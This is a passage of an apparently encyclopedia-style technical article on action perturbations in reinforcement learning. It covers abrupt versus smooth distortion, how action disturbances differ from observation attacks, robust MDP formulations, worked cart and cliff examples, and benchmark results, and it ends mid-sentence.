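# Action perturbations in reinforcement learning: abrupt and smooth distortion of what an agent does

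## What an action perturbation is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An action perturbation is any process that makes the action reaching the environment differ from the one the agent chose. A worn motor may deliver only 70 percent of the torque that a robot's controller commands. A person may shove the robot mid-step, or an intruder on the control network may send the motor a different command. Developers usually train such agents in simulation, where every command arrives intact, and an agent trained this way can fail badly on hardware that distorts its commands.

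### The loop, and where the disturbance enters

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each time step $t$, the agent reads the current state $s_t$ and selects an action $a_t$ using its policy $\pi$, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. The environment then returns the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action a torque for each joint, and the reward forward speed.

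Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, insert an extra module between the policy and the environment:

$$a'_t = D(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a'_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the intended action and $a'_t$ the executed action. The reward also depends on $a'_t$. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer library and benchmark, uses a slightly more general form, in which the executed action is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the state and the intended action. This covers both a motor that makes random errors and one that makes the same error every time. In the simplest case, a driving example from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), the policy steers at an angle $\alpha$, but the wheels turn by $\alpha + \epsilon$,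 so the car ends up in a different position in traffic.

An action perturbation takes a few lines of code to implement. Robust Gymnasium's *Action Disruptor* counts time steps and, at set intervals, adds a Gaussian error, a uniform error or a constant shift to the action just before the simulator runs. It then computes the effort penalty from the altered action, so the agent is penalized for torque it did not command.

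### What alters an action

The form of $D$ depends on what causes the perturbation. A weakened motor, or one with a badly calibrated amplifier, multiplies the command by some factor $k$. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) models actuator degradation this way and keeps the factor constant through each episode (one full run of the task). A biased actuator instead adds a constant to the command. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) lists actuator bias along with wind, contact forces and payload shifts as disturbances that physical systems constantly face.

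Faults in the control channel can be cruder. *GAINS* (2026), a study of robots that learn partly from human interventions, deliberately corrupts a robot arm's commands to test whether the policy recovers. In the cube-picking and box-arranging tasks, Gaussian noise corrupts the actions for a fixed number of consecutive steps, starting at a random moment. In a rope-straightening task, the corruption starts when the gripper touches the rope. It doubles the commanded motion and, in half the episodes, also flips the vertical command, so an attempt to lift the rope pushes it down.

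An attacker can do any of this deliberately. Schott and colleagues regard tampering with actuator commands as a realistic threat to industrial control systems. They also describe safety shields, which block actions that would break a safety rule and substitute safe ones. Shields also perturb actions under the definition above, although they are not designed to make the agent fail.

Delay and saturation, two common hardware effects, fit the definition but fit the simple formula less well. With a delay, the executed action is the one the policy chose several steps ago, so $D$ needs a memory. With saturation, the motor cuts off any command above its limit. The fine-tuning study excludes both on the grounds that they change the control dynamics and would require reformulating its method. Chen and colleagues classify saturation as an action shift and delay as a separate category.

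### Why a heavier load looks like a different command

A heavier load or a stickier joint leaves the command alone and changes how the machine responds to it. Researchers nevertheless often treat such changes as disturbed actions, and a pendulum shows why. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2000, trained a controller to swing up a pendulum that obeys

$$m l^2 \ddot\theta = -\mu \dot\theta + m g l \sin\theta + T,$$

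where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length, $\mu$ the friction coefficient, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $T$ the torque that the controller applies. In training, $m$ was 1 kg and $\mu$ was 0.01. Suppose that friction alone rises to 0.3. The extra term in the equation is $-0.29\,\dot\theta$, and it enters exactly where the torque does. The sticky pendulum therefore moves just as the original one would if something had replaced $T$ with $T' = T - 0.29\,\dot\theta$. If the mass also triples to 3 kg, a little algebra gives

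$$T' = \tfrac{1}{3}T - 0.09\,\dot\theta.$$

A heavier pendulum with more friction behaves like the original pendulum with a motor a third as strong and a drag that grows with speed. When Morimoto and Doya tested this combination, a standard reinforcement-learning controller failed to swing the pendulum up, while one trained against a worst-case disturbance succeeded. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings than the other.

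The same reasoning appears across the field. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats high friction as extra forces at the contact points, directed against the motion. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) likens a heavier robot to an opponent who pushes the other way. In the pendulum, the discrepancy $T' - T$ depends on the speed and on the command itself, so it persists from one instant to the next and can work against the controller for a long stretch. Such errors are therefore not independent noise, which is the reason Morimoto and Doya gave for doubting the usual Gaussian assumption and planning for the worst disturbance instead.

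The pendulum is an easy case because its one motor acts directly on its one joint. A hopping robot has motors at its joints and nothing to push against in the air, so no change in its joint torques can reproduce a sideways gust that shifts its whole body in flight. Schott and colleagues point out that, in general, perturbing actions can imitate only a limited range of changes in dynamics. Experiments with disturbing forces suggest similar caution. In *Taming the Adversary*, policies trained against a force also coped with changes in mass that were absent from training, but the benefit varied by task.

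### Judging a policy by its worst case

The value function of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The action-value function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ gives the same sum when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses all later actions. Most algorithms learn one or both functions using a recursion in which the value of a state equals the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

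If the disturbance $D$ follows a fixed and known random rule, none of this needs to change. The agent simply faces another MDP, with transition probabilities

$$P_D(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} D(a' \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a')$$

and a reward averaged in the same way, and ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it. The trouble is that nobody knows in advance which motor will weaken or when the shove will come. One answer is to guess a distribution over disturbances and optimise the average. The other is to fix a set of disturbances $\mathcal{D}$ and ask for the policy that does best against the worst of them:

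$$\max_\pi \min_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a'_t)\Big].$$

If we imagine that an adversary does the minimising, the problem becomes a two-player zero-sum game, in which the adversary loses whatever reward the agent gains. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Equilibrium play sometimes has to be random, because a predictable agent can be at a disadvantage against an adversary that adapts, just as any fixed choice in rock-paper-scissors loses to an opponent who has noticed it.

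An older framework, the robust MDP, applies the worst-case idea to the transition probabilities. The agent maximises its return under the worst probabilities in a given set $\mathcal{P}$. The classical algorithms assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can pick the worst probabilities separately for each state-action pair. This keeps the computation manageable but is less realistic, because a floor that is slippery in one state is usually slippery in the next. Very large sets are also a problem because, as Schott and colleagues note, a policy that must cope with every conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random.

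Action perturbations give a practical way to specify $\mathcal{P}$. Writing down a plausible set of transition probabilities for a walking robot is hard, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) gives the lack of real transition functions as its reason for perturbing actions instead. Tessler and colleagues need only one number, alpha, the adversary's share of control, which they use in two models. In the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability alpha. In the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the executed action is a weighted average of the two, with weight alpha on the adversary's. They prove that the PR-MDP is a special case of the robust MDP, with a rectangular set that alpha determines. However, this set contains only transition probabilities that disturbed actions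 can produce.

### Two meanings of "smooth"

The PR-MDP is abrupt and the NR-MDP smooth in the size of the error. An error can also be abrupt or smooth in time, independently of its size. Chen and colleagues' software keeps the two separate, with one setting for the magnitude of a perturbation and others for the rule for redrawing it and its schedule over an episode. Since an error can be abrupt or smooth in both size and time, there are four cases.

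| | Error may jump at each step | Error must drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Any action may end up in place of the intended one** | Abrupt: a fault swaps in an arbitrary command, as in the PR-MDP | Smooth in time only: a valve creeps open until commands no longer move it |
| **Only a bounded change** | Smooth in size only: the NR-MDP, or small fresh noise at every step | Smooth in both: a motor loses a few percent of its torque as it warms up |

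From here on, "abrupt distortion" means the upper left case, where an arbitrary action can replace the intended one in a single step. "Smooth distortion" covers the other three cases, and we state each time whether the limit is on size, rate of change, or both. The rate-limited kind is also called temporally coupled perturbation.

Real training set-ups do not always fit into one cell. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) trains controllers for skid-steer vehicles and disturbs the actuators of one controller with a random torque of at most 5 newton-metres, redrawn once a second. That controller makes 50 decisions a second, so the error stays constant for 50 steps and can then jump from one extreme to the other. Because of these jumps, the error is smooth only in size, even though it rarely changes. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) comes closer to drift. It tests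 robot policies under a random perturbation that is correlated from one step to the next, and increases the strength to make the task harder.

The literature does not use "abrupt" and "smooth" uniformly. Tessler and colleagues connect replacement with sudden pushes, and blending with a constant interfering force or an unexpected mass. These analogies are fine as intuition, but they match the mathematics only loosely. The blending adversary picks a new action from the state at every step. If actions range from −1 to 1, alpha is 0.1, and the agent always chooses 0, the executed action stays within 0.1 of 0 but can flip between +0.1 and −0.1 on successive steps, which a constant force would not do. The analogy with pushes is also imperfect, because a push often lasts for several steps, while in the PR-MDP control is drawn independently at each step. A push lasting a fifth of a second spans ten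 decisions of a controller running at 50 per second. With alpha at 0.1, the probability that the adversary controls ten given steps in a row is about one in ten billion.

Other papers use "abrupt" and "smooth" in different senses. Gu and colleagues apply "abrupt" to outside interventions in the robot's workspace, which change the environment but not the command. Schott and colleagues call uncertainties "smooth" when an agent can prepare for them by exploring with noisy actions, and contrast them with targeted attacks and abrupt changes in dynamics. Results about "smooth" perturbations in one paper may therefore not apply to those in another.

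### Where the idea came from

The worst-case view of disturbances comes from control engineering. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review that shares its short title with Morimoto and Doya's paper, traces it to H-infinity control, which engineers developed in the 1980s. An H-infinity controller limits the largest factor by which a disturbance $w$ can be amplified into an error $z$. Designing one is equivalent to solving a game in which the controller minimises, and the disturbance maximises, the integral of $z^2 - g^2 w^2$ over time, where $g$ is the amplification the designer will tolerate. Morimoto and Doya turned that game into a learning problem in which an "actor" and a "disturber" learn together, and a term in the reward penalises the disturber for large disturbances. Pinto and colleagues applied the scheme to neural-network policies and simulated walking robots in 2017. Their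 adversary pushes with limited force on chosen points of the body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. They considered giving it the agent's own controls, which they compared to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car, but preferred an adversary with powers that the agent lacks. Two years later, Tessler and colleagues did let the adversary alter the agent's actions, partly because applying forces to the body requires control over the simulator, whereas anyone who can intercept a command can alter an action. Work on the H-infinity approach has also continued. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, train four-legged robots against a learned disturber under an H-infinity constraint, and Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, treat the control of a quadrotor drone as the same kind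 of two-player game.

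## How disturbed actions differ from noisy observations

A worn motor and a faulty sensor can make a robot stumble in the same way, but they pose different problems for a learning agent. When the motor disturbs an action, the agent still sees the resulting state and can choose its next action accordingly, whereas a disturbed observation leads it to choose an action for a state it is not in.

### How the environment absorbs an action disturbance

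If the executed action depends only on the current state and the intended action, through a fixed rule $D$, the agent faces another MDP, with the disturbance averaged into the transition probabilities $P_D$. The states and actions are unchanged, so the standard theory still applies. If the MDP is finite and discounted, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. The agent does not need to know $D$, because it can learn from the transitions it experiences, as it would in any environment with unknown rules.

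The disturbance can still do harm, since a motor that fails to respond to half its commands will usually leave an MDP with a lower best return. The argument also requires that $D$ depend on nothing else. If a motor weakens as it heats up, $D$ depends on the temperature too. An agent that can read the temperature can treat it as part of the state, but if it can't, part of the state is hidden from it. The argument also doesn't cover a disturbance that depends on the agent's whole policy and not just on the action it picked.

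### When the agent cannot trust what it sees

An observation perturbation changes what the agent sees but not the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as a state-adversarial MDP. An adversary $\nu$ shows the agent a false state $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, while the environment transitions from the true state $s$.

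A fixed policy and a fixed observation adversary together act as a single policy, since each true state leads to a definite distribution over actions. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise describes the attacked agent as behaving as if it had a different policy. Disturbing observations therefore amounts to changing the policy, whereas an action disturbance is equivalent to a change in the environment.

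The distinction between disturbed actions and noisy observations matters less once a policy has finished training. An attacker with full control of the actuators can directly do anything that an observation attacker could trick the policy into doing. The reverse is false, because an observation attacker can only elicit actions that the policy takes in some state. The distinction matters more when we are choosing the policy. An agent whose actions are disturbed can still pick a separate response for each state, but if noisy observations make two states look the same, a policy without memory has to treat them the same.

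When an agent cannot tell states apart, acting randomly can help even without an adversary. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example with two states that look the same to the agent. Taking action A in one state, or action B in the other, brings a fixed penalty and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action can therefore get stuck and be penalized forever, while an agent that flips a coin picks the penalized action only half the time.

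With an adversary, Zhang and colleagues prove two results about which policies are best:

- There is a state-adversarial MDP with a random policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state.
- Under the strongest adversary, there is not always a stationary, memoryless policy (random ones included) that does at least as well as every other such policy in every state.

They prove both with one small example. It has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on pays 1 in state 1 and nothing elsewhere, while staying pays 1 in states 2 and 3 and nothing in state 1. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100. The adversary may show any state as any other. The values under the worst such adversary are:

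| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary (move on in 1, stay in 2 and 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row normally earns 100 from every state. The adversary reduces this to 0 by showing state 1 as state 2 and the other two states as state 1, so the agent always takes the action that gives no reward. The coin-flipper is unaffected because its actions don't depend on what it observes. The five deterministic policies missing from the table also earn 0, so no deterministic policy reaches 50 in all three states, which proves the first result. For the second result, a policy can earn 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it stays whatever it observes. That policy earns 0 from state 1, where the coin-flipper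 earns 50, so no policy is best from every state.

If the observations in the same example are left intact but a fault reverses the command on a random tenth of the steps, the agent sees the true state, requests the rewarded action, and gets it 90 percent of the time. This policy has a value of 90 from every state, and no policy can do better from any of them. If the fault reversed every command, the agent could learn to request the opposite action and would earn the full 100. The important difference from the observation problem is that the action problem has a policy that is best from every state. The gap between 50 and 90 means little, since an adversary that can show any state is much stronger than an occasional fault.

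Despite the second result, a best memoryless policy does exist for any single starting state in a finite example like this one. The result also depends on which states the adversary may show the agent. If it could only make a state look like others with the same best action, the ordinary best policy would lose nothing. The difficulty also arises with several agents. *What Is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* shows that neither an optimal policy nor a robust Nash equilibrium always exists in that setting, and proposes a different solution concept.

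Memory can also help an agent cope with noisy observations. If the errors are random with a known distribution, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the agent can combine many noisy readings into a better estimate of the state. Zhang and colleagues argue that a POMDP cannot describe an adversary, because it fixes the probabilities of each reading in advance. Memory still seems to help against an adversary, though. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that policies built on an LSTM, a neural network with memory, can be more robust to attacked observations. Memory is also useful for action faults when the agent does not know the fault in advance. Schott and colleagues note that recurrent networks can detect changed dynamics as well as reduce the effect of a single bad reading.

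### A worked example

Let the state be a single number $x$, say a cart's distance from a mark on the floor. At each step, the controller reads the position with an error $e$ and commands a move back by a fraction $k$ of the reading. The motor then adds an error $d$:

$$u = -k(x + e), \qquad x' = x + u + d.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$x' = (1-k)\,x - k e + d.$$

If $e$ and $d$ are constant and $k$ is between 0 and 2, the cart settles at

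$$x^* = \frac{d}{k} - e.$$

With a motor error of $d = 0.1$, $k = 0.5$ and perfect readings, the cart starts on the mark, moves to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and settles at 0.2. There the controller commands −0.1 at every step, which cancels the motor's error. Stronger feedback reduces this offset, and raising $k$ to 0.9 cuts it to about 0.11. With a sensor error of $e = 0.1$ and a perfect motor, the cart settles at −0.1 for every stable $k$, because the sensor reads zero there and the controller makes no correction.

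A controller with memory does even better against the motor offset. After one step it can compute $d = x' - x - u$ and subtract it from every later command, which removes the offset entirely. Memory doesn't help against the sensor error, because the reading $y = x + e$ obeys $y' = y + u$, just as it would with a working sensor, so no record of past readings and commands can reveal $e$. This is true only because the floor is the same everywhere. With a balancing pole, a sensor that reported a steady tilt while the pole stayed balanced would reveal the error.

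With random errors, by contrast, the choice of $k$ matters for both channels. If the motor error is fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at each step, the position has a long-run variance of $\sigma^2 / (k(2-k))$. Sensor noise of the same variance gives $k\sigma^2/(2-k)$. At $k = 0.5$ these are $1.33\sigma^2$ and $0.33\sigma^2$. A smaller $k$ reduces the effect of sensor noise, whereas the best response to motor noise is $k = 1$, which corrects the whole error at once.

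In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) consider systems where the command enters linearly, $\dot{x} = a(x) + B(x)u$. An action error turns $u$ into $u + \xi$, so it affects the state only through $B(x)$, in directions the motors can push. The worst action error of a given size pushes in the one that lowers the value function fastest. They treat errors in observations, states and physical parameters separately, arguing that one adversary strong enough to cover all four kinds of error would make the policy too conservative. They also warn that the filters used to estimate a state from noisy readings cannot infer a bias that depends on the state.

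### Why a smooth policy protects only one channel

A natural defence against bad readings is to make the policy less sensitive to them. Zhang and colleagues support this with a bound. Let $V_\pi$ be the value of a policy with accurate observations and $\tilde V_\pi$ its value under the worst observation adversary. Then

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; C\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

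where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The constant is $C = 2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward in absolute value. If the policy barely changes its action when the adversary changes the reading, the adversary can do little damage. The coin-flipper is the extreme case, with a distance of zero and no loss at all.

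The bound is a weak guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 19,800, while no policy can be worth more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. It is mainly useful as a reason to penalise sensitivity during training. Zhang and colleagues did this with three common learning algorithms across ten environments and greatly improved their resistance to strong observation attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar penalty. At each state the agent visits, the method searches nearby states for the one that changes the policy's output most, and penalises that change. The paper presents the method partly as a defence against measurement error.

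If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the command after the policy has produced it, the executed action is off by $\delta$ however smooth the policy is. Smoothing can even increase the error that follows. In the cart example, where $k$ is the controller's sensitivity to the sensor reading, lowering $k$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the variance caused by sensor noise from $0.33\sigma^2$ to $0.05\sigma^2$, but a constant motor error of 0.1 then moves the cart 1 unit off the mark instead of 0.2. Under a constant sensor error, the smoother controller drifts more slowly but ends up just as far off. This toy example shows that protection against disturbed observations need not carry over to disturbed actions, but it can't be used to predict how observation-trained networks rank on benchmarks with shifted actions.

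### Can an agent be defended against action attacks?

In their survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) report speculation that attacks on actions cannot be defended against because the action space is independent of the policy. They attribute this speculation to Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), who introduced two such attacks in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. That paper assumes an agent with no active defence, and suggests using the attacks to find an agent's vulnerable actuators and plan how to protect them.

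A policy can limit the damage from an attack on its actions, even though it can't stop the attacker from adding $\delta$ to its output. It still affects which states the agent visits, how much margin the agent leaves for error and what the agent does on the next step. In the cart example, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.9 almost halves the damage. The policy has no influence only when the attacker can replace every command with any other.

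There is also direct experimental evidence against the claim, from a group that includes several of the same researchers. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, used a simulated lunar lander with two engine commands, each between −1 and 1. Their attacker knows the policy network and shifts the commands towards actions that the policy considers unlikely, within a total budget of 1. The budget limits either the sum of the absolute shifts (the $\ell_1$ attack, which concentrates on one engine) or their Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ attack, which spreads across both). They trained seven agents against each attack for 15,000 episodes, with a perturbation at every step. The mean rewards were:

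| Agent | No attack | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.21 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Trained against $\ell_1$ | 2.21 | 2.39 | – |
| Trained against $\ell_2$ | 1.74 | – | 2.00 |

On this scale, a reward below 1 means the lander crashed or flew out of the frame, and a reward above 2.5 means it landed and switched off its engines. Ordinary agents did badly under attack, and adversarial training recovered most or all of the lost reward. But agents trained against the $\ell_2$ attack did worse than ordinary ones when there was no attack. The $\ell_1$ agents scored higher under attack (2.39 against 2.21), but the difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so I would not treat it as meaningful.

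Tan and colleagues used one simulated task and tested each agent on the kind of attack it had trained against, so a different attacker might do more damage. But one working defence is enough to refute the claim that no defence is possible. Adversarial training also halved the success rate of another action attack that Ilahi and colleagues themselves describe. If anything, simple adversarial training has worked less well against attacks on observations. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on the video game Pong that raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5, when a perfect score is +21.

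### Comparing the two channels directly

Two studies disturbed both actions and observations and compared how much each hurt performance. They tested algorithms published between 2015 and 2020, so their results may not apply to newer ones.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, used the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. They trained two standard agents, PPO and SAC, and two agents with adversaries, RARL (the method of Pinto and colleagues) and RAP (which uses a population of adversaries). They then disturbed the actions, observations or physics with white noise, a step, a brief impulse, a sawtooth wave or a triangle wave, and averaged the results over 25 episodes of up to 250 steps.

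The agents tolerated action disturbances better than the other two kinds. PPO performed almost perfectly with a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons. When a sawtooth or triangle wave disturbed the observations, all four agents quickly dropped to a return near zero. White noise and impulses were exceptions to this pattern. White noise did little harm to either actions or observations, while a two-step impulse disrupted the agents when applied to the action but hardly mattered when applied to the observation, even at very high values. This may be because an extreme reading can cause at most a couple of bad actions before the agent sees the true state again. The adversarially trained agents had no consistent advantage. Training with white noise did not help much either. PPO and RAP generally did best when trained without it, and noisy observations in training reduced their returns to almost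 nothing.

*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, *AI Open*, 2024) tested five algorithms on five simulated robots, with six random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. Its simpler attacks used no information about the policy and added errors to the observations or actions, with a budget set as a percentage of the signal or its range. Up to a budget of about 50 percent, observation attacks did as much damage as action attacks, and more on three of the robots. Beyond that, the damage from observation attacks levelled off, while the damage from action attacks kept growing up to 200 percent. On the HalfCheetah robot, observation attacks did most of their damage within the first 10 percent, whereas an action budget below 5 percent had little effect.

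The damage may level off because the policy can only choose actions from its usual range, so once a reading is nonsense, distorting it further doesn't make the resulting action much worse. Action attacks aren't limited in this way at these budgets. An error that opposes the command cancels it at 100 percent of the command's size and reverses it at 200 percent.

Some individual results differ from these averages. On the four-legged Ant robot, errors that opposed the agent's actions raised the reward for most algorithms, which Liu and colleagues take as a hint that the original policies were not optimal. Ant also accounts for much of the continued decline under large action attacks. The ranking of algorithms changed with the type of attack. SAC was among the most robust against the simple attacks, but lost a large part of its reward to even a small action attack that used knowledge of its network.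 As the attack budget grew, attacks that used such knowledge became about equally damaging whether they altered actions or observations.

Neither study can really show whether an agent is more vulnerable through its sensors or its motors, because disturbances of the same numerical size are not equally severe on the two channels. Glossop and colleagues measured action disturbances in newtons, and observation disturbances in metres, radians and their rates of change. An error of 0.2 in the pole's angle is more than 11 degrees, while a force of 0.2 newtons is about the weight of a 20-gram letter. The cart-pole also has four readings and only one command, so under the same limit on each number, an attacker can alter four values through the observations but only one through the action. Percentages remove the units, but 10 percent of a joint angle and 10 percent of a torque still have no common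 physical meaning.

In the cart example, a reading error of $e$ has exactly the same effect as an action error of $-ke$, so the relative effect of sensor and motor errors depends on the policy. With constant errors of 0.1 and $k = 0.5$, the motor error moves the cart by 0.2 and the sensor error by 0.1. With $k = 1.5$, the motor error moves it by only 0.07, and the sensor error has the larger effect. A fairer comparison would base each perturbation budget on the faults of real sensors and motors, and report how far each disturbance moves the executed action.

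## Abrupt distortion by replacing the action

In the PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. If the agent follows the policy $\pi$ and the adversary the policy $\bar\pi$, the executed action in state $s$ follows the mixture

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

Tessler and colleagues judge the agent's policy by its return against the adversary that does the most damage:

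$$v_\alpha^{\pi} = \min_{\bar\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^{\text{mix}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The adversary sees the same state as the agent and chooses from the same actions. It can pick the same action as the agent, so alpha is an upper limit on how often the executed action differs from the one the agent chose.

### A path beside a cliff

A small example shows how much caution this produces. A walker can take three steps along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal with a reward of 10, but a fall gives a reward of −100 and ends the walk. A detour always gives a reward of 6. Rewards are not discounted. The adversary can take control only on the three steps beside the cliff, where the most damaging move is to step off.

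With alpha at 0.1, the walker survives all three steps with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the short path is worth

$$0.729 \times 10 - 0.271 \times 100 = -19.8.$$

We can get the same number by working backwards, as most of the algorithms below do. Just before the last step, the walker has a 0.9 chance of earning 10 and a 0.1 chance of losing 100, so its position is worth −1. One step earlier, its position is worth $0.9 \times (-1) - 0.1 \times 100 = -10.9$, and at the start of the path it is worth −19.8.

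For a general alpha, the short path is worth $110(1-\alpha)^3 - 100$, and the detour becomes better once alpha exceeds about 1.2 percent. The threshold is low because a fall is 110 points worse than reaching the goal, while the detour gives up only 4. The short path is therefore worth taking only if the total chance of falling over its three steps is at most 4 in 110, or about 3.6 percent. With thirty steps along the edge, the threshold for alpha would drop to about 0.12 percent. When mistakes are irreversible, a small change in alpha can make a very different policy the best one.

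### Why the best policy need not be random

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from executing action $a$ in state $s$ when all later steps remain open to replacement. If the agent picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the expected return is $(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,Q(s,b)$. The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second. The optimal values therefore satisfy

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

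Randomness helps in rock-paper-scissors because the payoff depends on the combination of the two moves. In the PR-MDP, only one of the two actions reaches the environment, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its choice and can take the action with the highest value. Tessler and colleagues prove that a PR-MDP with discounting and finitely many states always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. This does not always hold in the NR-MDP, which blends the two actions.

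For the same reason, the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. An adversary that knows the agent's policy before choosing its own does no more damage than one that has to commit first, even though knowing the other player's choice is an advantage in most games.

The agent still has to plan for the adversary, because $Q$ includes the damage from later replacements. It can't affect a replacement on the current step, but it can avoid states where one would do a lot of damage, which is why the walker takes the detour. If the adversary could also take over at the fork in the path, the walker's expected return would fall, but its choice would be the same.

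### The transitions that alpha implies

When we rewrite the PR-MDP as a robust MDP, the set of possible transition probabilities is

$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \{(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^{\bar\pi} : \bar\pi \text{ any policy}\},$$

where $P^{\bar\pi}$ gives the transitions under the adversary's policy. Rewards mix in the same way. The reward and the transition have to come from the same replacement action, since an adversary that could combine the reward of one action with the transition of another would be stronger than the PR-MDP allows.

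R-contamination looks similar but disturbs the outcome instead of the action. In *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the state transition can be perturbed arbitrarily with a small probability $R$. On the cliff, the walker could then end up over the edge even from the detour, which is safe in the PR-MDP because no action available there leads over the edge. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to action replacement by requiring the worst next state to be a neighbour of the current one.

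### Solving the game by policy iteration

If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, a procedure called probabilistic robust policy iteration finds the optimal policy. It starts from any adversary policy $\bar\pi_0$ and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary's policy $\bar\pi_k$ fixed and find the agent's best response $\pi_k$.
2. Compute the value $v_k$ of this pair of policies. Then, in every state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest immediate reward plus discounted next value under $v_k$.

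The procedure stops when neither policy changes. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) shows that the first step is an ordinary MDP for any fixed replacement policy, so any standard solver can handle it. In most two-player games, the second step would require solving a small max-min problem in every state. Here the agent's term drops out, so the second step only requires taking a minimum.

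In the soft version, the adversary moves only part of the way towards its new policy $\bar\pi'$:

$$\bar\pi_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k + \eta\,\bar\pi', \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ recovers the original procedure. Tessler and colleagues show that $\bar\pi'$, the policy that takes the lowest-valued action in every state, is also the policy that the Frank–Wolfe gradient method would move towards. They use this connection to adapt the scheme to neural networks, where the guarantees no longer hold.

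With exact computation, each round multiplies the largest error in the value function by at most

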